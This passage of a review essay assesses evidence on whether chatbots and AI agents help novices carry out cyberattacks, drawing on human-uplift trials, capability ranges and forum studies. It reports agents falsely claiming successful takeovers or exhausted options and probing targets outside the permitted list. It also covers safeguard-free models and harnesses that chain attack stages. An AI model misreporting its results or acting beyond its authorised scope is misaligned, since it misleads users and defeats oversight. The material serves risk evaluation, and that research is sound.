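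The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour, without the chatbot, and 39 in the second, with it. This is a 22% increase, from about 1.0 to 1.3 phases per person. On phases they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster per phase with the chatbot. None of them took full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the chatbot, though they were slightly faster on those they completed.

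None of these differences in completion was statistically significant. For novices, the p-value was 0.34, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in three if the chatbot had no effect.

The figures are even harder to interpret because everyone used the chatbot in the second hour. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine people attacked first. This evened out differences between the machines, but novices may still have done better with the chatbot simply because they had already practised for an hour. If half the participants had used the chatbot first, the team could have estimated the effect of practice and removed it. The chatbot was also at a disadvantage because some sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings, and some participants hesitated to interrupt its long answers because they wanted to leave complete records for the researchers.

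Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but in the appendix they correctly write that they cannot tell whether the observed gain came from the model, chance or unmeasured bias. They acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite it as an example of an under-powered design.

The novices thought the chatbot had helped. Of the 31, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, and 16 said it had helped them towards their goals "quite a bit" or "a lot". They also reported a significant drop in mental effort. But their opinions of the chatbot barely correlated with how much time they saved, so beginners may be poor judges of whether advice is helping them. Still, people are more likely to continue work that feels easier, which would fit the motivational side of onboarding. A one-hour session is too short to test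 whether the chatbot has this effect.

One of the experts complained that the chatbot "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt", although it was good at weighing up possible next steps. A novice with a Llama 3 model would therefore have had to choose the exploit, the hardest decision, with less skill than an expert.

### Other people, more time, better tools

Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that the right incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. However, more effort would probably raise success rates in both groups, so its effect on uplift is unclear. The measured uplift could even fall if chatbots help mainly by keeping discouraged people working, since people with a strong reason to continue would benefit less from that help.

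The time limit is a more serious problem, and it can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a chatbot makes novices twice as fast. A task that takes them 12 hours alone then takes 6 with AI. Under an eight-hour limit, only the novices with AI finish, so a time saving looks like a new ability, even though both groups would finish if they had 20 hours. If a task takes 40 hours alone and 20 with AI, nobody finishes within eight hours, and a large benefit is measured as zero. Some of the failures on the harder chains could have happened for this reason.

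The difficulty of using unfamiliar tools is partly a fair test of novices and partly an artefact of the trial. Real beginners also struggle with the command line and with programs they have never used, and a chatbot might help them with this. Meta reduced the difficulty by accepting only people who knew the command line, giving them machines with hacking tools already installed, and having staff on hand for support. A real novice has to set everything up alone, but can also spend a month getting used to the tools and the chatbot before attacking anyone.

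The strongest objection is that the models in the RAND trial are out of date. They are from August 2025 or earlier, and an AI agent has since solved the same challenges. In December 2026, two OpenAI models passed the hardest test that the UK AI Security Institute had built. The test simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

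A model that can carry out an attack can presumably also give better advice about it, so the 2025 result may not hold for novices using later models. The trial doesn't show whether novices failed to carry out good advice or were given bad advice that would have failed for anyone. Only the first would support the execution argument. In the biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the chatbot group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the transcripts and found that bad advice was common, as they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* If the hacking advice of 2025 was similarly unreliable, better models could raise the success of novices who still do every step by hand.

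A newer trial also shows that a small study can detect a large effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paid 40 people to attack a practice network for eight hours. The researchers paired them by experience of penetration testing, which means attacking systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random got an AI agent and the other worked without AI. Of the 20 people with the agent, 13 got a result on a machine inside the network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The gain is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

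The person with the agent also scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score came from someone working without AI.

These participants were not novices, and their experience seems to have mattered. When the researchers ran the same agent on its own, it never got inside the network. In one session the agent reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to search more widely and it found a way in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped, although 13 others got through, nearly all by the same route. A novice has less reason to doubt what the AI reports and would probably stop more often.

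## Experiments on single parts of an attack

Almost nobody in the RAND trial finished the harder attack chains, so the completion figures can't show whether chatbots helped with individual steps. Other researchers have tested smaller tasks, on which novices are more likely to make progress. One team graded chatbots' answers without involving novices. A second team watched beginners try to run code they were given, and a third watched people try to understand an unfamiliar program.

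### Answers graded without a novice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the RAND trial, has also tested how much chatbots help with fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models about romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to repeating the fraud on a larger scale, and wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage. Police and policy experts checked that the questions were realistic. The researchers stated a criminal purpose in half of the conversations and an innocent one in the rest.

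Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded more than 20,000 answers on two six-point scales. One scale, actionability, measures how directly a criminal could use the answer. The other, information access, measures how far the answer goes beyond what a web search would find.

| Grade | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | General information | No better than a basic search |
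| 3 | A tailored draft that needs more work | Better organised than the user's own research |
| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed instructions, with help for when things go wrong |
| 5 | A tool that works under human supervision | Original or hard-to-find details |
| 6 | A tool that needs hardly any direction | Predictions of future developments |

For actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. For information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. The remaining quarter scored 3. These answers might save a criminal some research but did not give detailed instructions. Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give minimal practical help with complex crimes.

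Experts judged what a web search would find, but nobody searched for the same information, which weakens the comparison with web search. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An answer could also get a 2 because its facts are easy to find, yet still help a novice who wouldn't have understood the web pages.

The grades also depend on both a model's readiness to answer and its ability. A capable model that refuses to answer gets a 1, while a weak model that attempts an answer may get a 2. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning their safeguards had been removed, and 22.5% of their answers got at least a 4 for actionability. When the questions gave an innocent purpose, one of these two, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted actionability of all 14 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest.

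UK AISI's summary of the work, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safeguards matter more than capability. That may well be true of these 14 models, but both uncensored models were small, so the test doesn't show how useful a leading model would be without safeguards. More than half of the configurations tested were versions of Claude, so the overall percentages depend heavily on how one company's models respond to such requests.

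Because the test involved no novices, it could overstate or understate how much a chatbot helps them. Experts helped refine the questions, and a beginner might ask worse ones. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. But Mai and colleagues fixed all the questions in advance, so no user could report that the first attempt had failed and ask what to do next. The test therefore leaves out much of what a chatbot offers beyond a web page.

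Fraud is also an imperfect stand-in for hacking, since a romance scam depends on persuasion and planning and has no exploit that can fail. The simulated experts in SaferAI's risk models expected AI to help amateur phishers most. The low grades give that expectation little support, though refusals may have lowered them.

### Code in the hands of novices

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, tested AI as a source of the ready-made code that script kiddies have always relied on. They designed eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might realistically attempt with few resources, and divided each into steps that experts had judged feasible. Most of the ten models produced functionally complete code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini came closest to code that an attacker could use without changes. The models rarely refused to help with individual steps, even when they identified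 the safety concerns in a separate test.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks, either with AI-written code or with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The true gain could be small or nearly two steps, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A second analysis estimated, for each task, how often a randomly chosen participant with code would do better than one without it. If code made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The combined estimate for the eight tasks was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, so the result is not statistically significant.

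The two results are compatible, because the analysis by task has much less power. If the 101 attempts were spread evenly over the eight tasks, each task would have six or seven with code and about as many without it. By a standard formula, a comparison between groups that small has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the margin to about 12 points, close to the interval that Che and colleagues report. If the true figure were 59%, a study of this size would detect the effect only about a third of the time.

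The analyses also measure different things. The 59% depends only on who got further, so finishing one step ahead counts the same as finishing four steps ahead. The average number of steps also reflects the size of the lead, so it can show a benefit that the 59% mostly misses, but a few people who got a long way can have a large influence on it. One able novice may have done well on several tasks, so 101 attempts by 38 people contain less information than attempts by 101 different people would.

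The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If each task were a coin toss, that group would lead in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. Together, the results make a benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Che and colleagues also found signs of skill-levelling. Among people who completed tasks both with and without code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers.

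Part of that could be luck, depending on how the researchers identified the weaker performers. If they ranked people by how far they got without code, some near the bottom would be weak, but others would have had a bad day or an unsuitable task and would tend to do better next time without any help. Some at the top would have been lucky and would tend to do worse. If people's results on two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the top and bottom groups would shrink by about half without any code. To separate the effect of code from luck, researchers could have some novices attempt two tasks without code and measure how much the gap closes.

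### Understanding an unfamiliar program

To find a new flaw in a program, an attacker usually has to understand how the program works, often without its source code. Working this out from the finished program is called reverse engineering, and defenders do it too, for instance to study malware. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, tested whether AI helps people reverse engineer programs.

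Of the 48 participants, 24 classified themselves as novices and 24 as experts. The novices averaged about two years' experience of reverse engineering and the experts about six, so these novices already had some working skill. Each person studied one program with AI and another without it. The programs were of similar difficulty, and each had a hidden string that an intruder could obtain by exploiting the program's weaknesses. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could obtain the string, but didn't have to obtain it themselves.

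Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with a point for each important feature the participant had understood and a final point for a fully correct solution. They divided the score by the time taken:

understanding rate = points ÷ minutes

With AI, the novices' average rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of 98.55% based on the unrounded rates. This was not significantly different from the experts' rate, whether or not the experts used AI. The experts gained little from AI, and their gain was not statistically significant.

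The rate combines speed with depth. Someone who scores three points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04 points per minute. They could raise it to 0.07 by scoring the same three points in 43 minutes or just over five points in 75 minutes, but only the second would mean that they understood more of the program. Over all sessions, with and without AI, novices scored about 3.1 points out of 8 and experts about 4.8. The finding that novices reached expert level therefore applies to points per minute and does not mean that they could solve whatever an expert could. With 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that the two groups were equal.

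The novices' results varied widely around the average. Basque and colleagues found that five of the ten people with the highest rates when using AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten with the lowest. Access to the same tools evidently did not bring every novice up to expert level.

The best performers asked an average of 1.7 questions about each function (a section of a program that does a particular job), compared with 3.4 for the worst. They also tended to ask when they first looked at a function and then work on it themselves. People who are stuck ask more questions, so repeated questions may be a result of poor understanding rather than its cause, and these findings don't show that beginners should ask less.

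AI was most useful for recognising standard methods, such as common ways of encoding or compressing data. It correctly named 85% of the functions that used them, compared with 66% for people. For the other functions, the figures were 57% for AI and 65% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results fit the division between knowledge and skill quite well. A model can match code to the published descriptions of standard methods, but a part that one programmer invented for one program has no such description.

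### False flaws and unchecked answers

The AI did worst at finding vulnerabilities. Participants who used it more for this tended to understand less of the program (correlation −0.35). Some may have turned to it because they were already confused, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that it harmed their understanding.

The clearest harm was to three participants who reported a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers often exploit, in a program that had none. The AI had suggested it to all three, each time in a different function, and they spent more than three times the average time on those functions. After trying the feature, one novice felt "better off searching for the vulnerability myself".

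However, AI did not increase the total number of write-ups with mistakes. Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, ten by people with AI and ten by people without it. Only people with AI described a flaw that did not exist. The paper does not support a summary from EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, which attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to AI suggestions, because the 20 cases include mistakes by people who had no AI.

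False flaws were probably harder to dismiss in this study because participants could read the program but not run it or use a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. Someone who could do both could test a suspected flaw and might soon find that it wasn't there. But a novice may not know how to build the test, or may assume that a failed test was their own mistake and keep trying.

The models were also old. Participants used GPT-4o by default and could choose others from the same period. UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and found further improvement on CTF exercises and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The results on vulnerabilities therefore show what can happen when a model is wrong and the user can't tell, but they are a poor guide to how often current models report false flaws.

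### Why progress on a step may not complete an attack

The same average gain in steps can come with very different numbers of completed attacks. Suppose ten novices each get through two steps of a five-step task without help. The average gain is 0.9 steps if code helps nine of them complete one more step, and also if it helps only three of them but they complete all three remaining steps. Nobody finishes the task in the first case, while three people do in the second. Che and colleagues' figure of 0.88 steps could come from either pattern or a mixture. Only a count of completed chains, such as Aguirre and colleagues made in the RAND trial, would distinguish the two patterns.

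Failures add up over several steps, but less so when the user can find and repair faults. Suppose an attack needs five pieces of code, and each works the first time in 80% of cases. A novice who can repair a quarter of the faults would get each piece working 85% of the time and all five working 44% of the time. Someone who can repair three-quarters of the faults would get all five working 77% of the time.

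This difference shrinks when the code is more reliable. If 95% of the pieces worked the first time, the novice would finish 83% of the time and the more skilled person 94%. Being unable to repair code is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the code is unreliable.

The calculation assumes that the user notices each fault. An error message makes a failure in code obvious, but a false explanation may go unnoticed. A novice who believes in a flaw that doesn't exist may spend the evening on an exploit that can never work, even if the chatbot's later advice about the exploit is correct. A mistake about how a network is arranged may do no harm until two steps later, when it is much harder to trace.

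Users also have to give the AI the right information. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in which teams could use an AI assistant. Poor instructions and missing context from the players were often a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning. The teams handed over larger parts of the work to the AI as the contest went on.

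In the reverse-engineering study, by contrast, people who often used AI for such work did no better than people who rarely did, but this may be because most participants hardly needed to write instructions. They could right-click on a function and choose from six features, each with a prompt that the researchers had prepared. Free conversation made up only 75 of the 1,517 uses of AI. Experiments that supply the prompts may therefore overstate how much help a novice would get from an ordinary chatbot.

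Che and colleagues had good reason to use steps that experts considered feasible, but this choice tends to exclude the steps at which a novice's attack would be most likely to fail. An attacker who isn't given a prepared task also has to work out the steps himself, and change them if the target differs from what he expected. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, based its *CyScenarioBench* tests on a similar criticism. It argues that tests of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and the way their steps depend on one another.

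Some crimes, like phishing, have so few steps that help with one of them matters a lot. Someone who steals a password, for example, can sell it to a more capable criminal instead of breaking into the network himself. Che and colleagues designed their tasks around what low-skill attackers could realistically try, so completing an extra step in those tasks may bring a novice closer to doing harm than completing an extra step in one of RAND's long chains.

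## Tests in which an AI agent carries out the steps

An AI agent works in a loop, using the result of each command to choose the next, until it reaches its goal or runs out of turns or money. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* calls this a "plan–act–observe loop".

An agent working in a loop does the debugging that defeats many novices. When an exploit fails with a one-line error, the agent can check several possible causes in the time a novice needs to copy the error into a chatbot. It also reads the whole output, including details that a novice wouldn't think to mention.

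Chatbot users often come close to forming such a loop themselves, by relaying commands and output that an agent would handle directly. At the live capture-the-flag (CTF) contest described in that study, players typically ran whatever command the assistant suggested and pasted back the output. The median time between the suggestion and the pasted output was 23 seconds, and players hardly ever rejected a command after reading it. The person who wrote the contest's challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

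Even if an agent's ideas are no better than a novice's, it can succeed much more often by making more attempts. If each attempt to fix an error works 30% of the time, a novice who gives up after three attempts gets past the error 66% of the time, and an agent that makes up to ten attempts gets past it 97% of the time. If an attack produces five such errors, the novice gets past all of them 12% of the time and the agent 87% of the time.

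This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the agent's chances if it has misunderstood the problem. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misunderstanding each error, in which case none of its attempts to fix that error can work. It will then overcome all five errors at most 33% of the time, however long it tries. The reviewer of the contest logs saw both agents and inexperienced players keep refining a solution that could never work. Someone who spots the misunderstanding can rescue the attack, but spotting it takes some skill.

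### RAND's challenges, solved by an agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues published a test of Claude Code on the challenges from RAND's human trial. The agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two publicly available Anthropic models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees for all of them totaled less than $20.

The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and the only human help was light supervision to deal with programs that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, even without expertise.

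That inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it on novices. They operated the agent themselves, and two of them had also worked on the human trial. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, which makes it easier to judge whether an agent is stuck. A frozen program can look much like a slow one. A novice might wait three hours for it and decide that the agent can't do the job, or might restart it and carry on. Giving the agent to people like those in the human trial would show how often each happens.

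In at least one run, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could in the same way exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The time and cost of that run therefore understate what a complete attack would take.

Nobody tried to detect the agent or shut it out of the targets. Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises may soon be so easy that they won't reveal differences between strong models, and they want future tests to include active defenders. Those tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

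The live CTF contest comes closer than RAND's two studies to separating the effect of using an agent from the effect of newer models. Contestants could consult three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5) through a chatbot, and the researchers ran agents based on the same models on the same 17 challenges.

The best agent, which used Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points. Working on its own, it would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, compared with 24 hours for the contest, and cost less than $100. The players also had access to Sonnet 4.5, so the result suggests that the form of help matters a lot even when the model stays the same.

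The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. The researchers gave them up to three attempts at each challenge and tried 12 combinations of model and agent software, so the best result partly reflects selection. Only 41 of the 95 contestants took part in the study, so many on the scoreboard may not have used the study's chatbot. Agents also solved about 10 percentage points fewer of the reverse-engineering challenges than people did.

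The winning agent's score still depended heavily on the model, falling from 4,900 with Sonnet 4.5 to 1,100 with Haiku 3.5. Persistence may help an agent less when its model is weak, because the agent can keep repeating the model's mistakes.

### Experienced testers and a cheaper agent

Yu and colleagues also used Claude Code in their penetration-testing experiment, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper open model. The fees came to about 5% of what they paid the participants, or roughly $7.50 per person.

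The practice network had an outer zone reachable from outside and three internal networks behind a firewall. Participants received one address and a list of permitted targets, and had to discover everything else. They earned between one and eight points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity. People with the agent averaged 66 points, and people without it averaged 27. The medians were further apart, at 56.5 and 13, because a few people did very well without the agent.

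All 40 participants gained a foothold in the outer zone, but those with the agent succeeded far more often at the next stage, moving inwards. In the RAND trial, chatbots had helped novices mainly with the first questions. An agent that helps with the later steps is a bigger problem for the execution argument, which depends on advice not helping with those steps.

However, none of these participants was a novice. In each group of 20, three had extensive experience of real penetration testing, ten had worked independently for a sustained period, six had established hands-on experience, and one had worked on some practical projects. Because only one person in each group was at the lowest level, the experiment cannot show whether less experienced people gain more from an agent than others do, or less.

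When Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone for the same length of time, it found 22 weaknesses and scored 76 points, more than the average participant who had its help. However, every weakness was in the outer zone. The agent kept finding more weaknesses in one application there and got no further into the network. One participant's agent stalled on the same application until the participant sent it to a different one. Of the 13 participants who had the agent and got inside, 12 got in through that other application.

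Yu and colleagues conclude that getting deep into the network remains difficult without a person, at least with this agent. The evidence is thin, because they ran the agent alone only once. Seven of the 20 people who had the agent also failed to get inside, so if the agent alone were as likely to succeed as they were, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. Twenty runs would have been a much better test, and cheap at these prices.

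Records of the sessions are better evidence of what people contributed. The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times, with a median of 44 interventions each, or about one every 11 minutes. Nearly half of the interventions set a direction, such as a new target or method. Only 40, fewer than 4%, pointed out a mistake. The largest share came while the agent was trying to extend access it already had. This suggests that the agent handled most of the debugging and the person mainly decided what it should do next.

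Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher (correlation 0.70). Their guidance may have helped, but a run that is going well also gives a person more decisions to make. Of two participants who each used about 500 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), one intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third participant scored 126 with only 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens, so heavy use of the agent may partly substitute for close guidance.

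Some of the guidance that participants gave the agent drew on experience a novice wouldn't have. One participant noticed that an exploit was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and took full control of an internal machine. But the agent also sometimes corrected the person. In another session, it pointed out that the participant had misread information about how the network was connected, and the participant changed the next tests accordingly.

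### Whether agents help the weak or the strong

Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta used in its trial, reported that elite teams gained a great deal from AI in its NeuroGrid contest, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The contest involved 120 AI teams and 958 human teams. If agents do the debugging, one might instead expect them to narrow the gap between skilled and less-skilled teams.

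However, the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with differences between the people who chose to use it. Strong engineers may be more likely to build a good agent, and they would have done well without one. Some weaker teams may have turned to AI because they could not solve the challenges by hand. Together, these choices could make AI appear to help skilled teams more, even if it helped every team equally. Hack The Box also sells hacking training, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human skill still matters.

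In the live CTF study, 64% of players who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI reached intermediate or high scores, and 91% solved several challenges. Of the players who lacked both, 85% solved at most one. At first sight, experience with AI can largely make up for not knowing how to hack.

But the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, and "high" meant more than five. People in the "high" group had therefore practised hacking, even if a chatbot helped them throughout. The result shows that such practice may replace some conventional study. It is much weaker evidence about people attempting their first attack, even if they use chatbots every day for other purposes.

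Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the chatbot, compared with 27% for those with less. Some of the weakest players repeatedly submitted the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time. One player with no background in any of the contest's subjects did better by asking for explanations and using them in the next request, and finished second among the players at that level. That player's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

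The gap might be smaller with an agent than with the chatbot these players used, because an agent writes many of its own instructions and supplies its own context. According to the study, the agents succeeded because they avoid the bottleneck of poor prompting. Beginners who can't write a good prompt may therefore gain the most from an agent that works without good guidance, but experienced users keep their advantage if the agent needs it.

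The closest test of a beginner with an agent had one participant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one of its two authors, an undergraduate, for almost a year. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent framework, first on practice challenges and then on five challenges from Austria's national contest. For comparison, the authors surveyed 29 people who had attempted the national challenges.

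The agent gave her an overview of unfamiliar tasks and a structure to follow, which made starting less daunting. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each. One would expect an agent to help a beginner this way, because trying an idea that fails takes minutes instead of an evening.

She had no experience of penetration testing, but she had spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems. She could presumably read an error message and install a missing component, abilities that novices lack according to the execution argument. The other author also knew the framework and its developers. The case makes it plausible that an agent can help a technically able beginner get started, but one participant is too few to tell how often it would, and people without her background might find it harder.

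### AISI's hardest range

The strongest agents of late 2026 need much less guidance than the one Yu and colleagues tested. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling the latest result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

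AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, or simulated network, in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview had completed an earlier range in April, but that one imitated a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in.

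*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only a starting machine and a goal. They formed ideas about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In the five-step example, the agent's main advantage was reliability at every step. Here the agents stayed on course for many hours without anyone redirecting them, which the earlier, cheaper agent had failed to do in its only run without human help.

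AISI measured what the models can do and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. It had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test doesn't show how far the agents would have got with them in place. A novice with an ordinary account would face refusals.

The agents also had an advantage that AISI did not intend, because a mistake in the network's configuration let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons.

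Other differences from a real company could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, so the agents did not have to deal with systems that most organisations rely on. But it also has no real users to deceive and none of the old, neglected equipment that often gives attackers an easy way in.

Experts had told the agents to obtain one particular administrator's credential, because holding it would prove control of the research part of the network. A novice might not know that such a credential exists, but a vaguer request may be enough. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that a real attacker often gave vague instructions and left Claude to fill in the gaps.

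### What the person still has to do

Somebody had to set up the agent in every one of these tests. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, but say this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help. Chatbot advice could therefore help novices in a way that the trials of advice could not detect. A novice who can't follow an explanation of an exploit may well manage to follow instructions for installing a program that can then attempt the attack.

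Setting up an agent well takes more than installing it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by Booz Allen, a US contractor. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while the top model scored 80. When the testers added a harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Claude Sonnet 5 rivalled the top model. Anthropic similarly regards the systems that attackers build around a model as a more durable sign of a dangerous attacker. Its higher-risk users design these systems so that the model can link the stages of an attack with very little human input.

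Novices can't build a good harness, but they may not need to, because they can copy one once somebody publishes it, just as script kiddies have always copied exploits. The need for skill in setting up agents therefore protects potential victims only until someone who has that skill shares their work.

An attacker also has to choose a target. In all these tests the researchers chose it in advance, and in the CTF exercises they also guaranteed that there was something to find. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The paper did not study hacking, but an attacker and an agent could divide the work in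 a similar way. A novice may not know which organisations are exposed or which stolen data would be worth anything. Cheap agents make that ignorance matter less, since an attacker can use them to try many targets and see which attacks succeed.

A novice can leave the steps to an agent, but it is harder to avoid judging the agent's output. In the penetration-testing experiment, experts rejected 26% of the weaknesses reported by people with the agent, compared with about 19% in the other group. The agent's users also reported far more weaknesses, so they had about five rejected reports each, compared with about one each in the other group. Some reports described a suspected weakness as a successful takeover, and others named the wrong machine. Agents also left real results out of their reports until participants asked them to check their earlier notes.

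A false success matters less to a criminal than to a professional tester, who has to give the client an accurate report. If the agent claims to have copied a customer database, the attacker can open the file to check. A false failure is more of a problem for a novice, because when an agent wrongly reports that it has tried everything, there is nothing to inspect. A stubborn novice might still tell it to continue, since that takes little effort.

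These tests reveal least about the skill of avoiding detection. RAND's targets had no defenders, and nobody responded to alerts in Zero Energy. Agents can also be hard to control. Yu and colleagues gave everyone a list of permitted targets, but 15 of the 20 people with the agent tried a target outside it at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. The group with the agent made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for most of the 505. Criminals have no such list, but an agent that probes machines its user didn't mean to target gives defenders more to notice.

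An agent that keeps retrying can make up for a novice's inability to debug, but its failures can also expose the attack. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of alerting a defender, the chance of detection is 18% after ten failures and 64% after fifty. An experienced attacker might notice that the agent is risking detection and stop it, while a novice might mistake the activity for progress. If nobody reads the alerts, the number of failures is limited only by how much the user is willing to pay.

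## What cybercrime forums show about beginners' use of AI

Researchers chose the task and supplied the AI in all the tests described so far, but beginners on cybercrime forums choose their own tasks and tools, and many write about what they do. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used such posts to study how criminals have taken up AI since the release of ChatGPT. They found little sign that AI had helped beginners make up for their lack of skill.

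The title refers to two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang for one person. In "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier for newcomers to start, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. "Vibercrime" comes from "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it, with little attention to the code. Hughes and colleagues found traces of both futures, but nothing as dramatic as either.

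### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. Anyone can join the forums in the study. Some are on the ordinary web and others are on the dark web, reached through anonymity networks such as Tor. Their subjects range from breaking into accounts to romance scams and cheating at video games.

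The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread (a discussion on one topic) with at least one match. Removing threads started before November 2022 left 97,895, the latest from 10 December 2025. Many have little to do with AI, since a single use of the word "model" was enough to include a thread.

They then chose threads for close reading in three ways. They drew 300 at random, spread over forums and dates, and another 300 from threads that a computer had grouped by subject. They also had a language model pick out threads that seemed to be about vibe coding or hacking with AI, which produced 2,603. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

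So the language model had selected about four-fifths of the threads that the researchers read closely. Hughes and colleagues warn that this selection would have been misleading on its own, because it made vibe coding look far more common than it was in the other two samples. They had also asked the model to label threads in which somebody described overcoming a barrier with AI's help. It applied that label to 106 threads, about one in a thousand, but its choice of label was nearly always wrong, so the researchers discarded the results. The study has no count of beginners who said AI had helped them, and its conclusions about beginners rest on the researchers' reading of the threads.

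### Dark AI and ready-made scripts

"Dark AI" products are chatbots sold to criminals as free of safeguards, often with the claim that their developers trained them on hacking material. WormGPT is the best-known example. If novices mainly lacked knowledge, and safeguards kept other chatbots from supplying it, these products should help beginners a lot.

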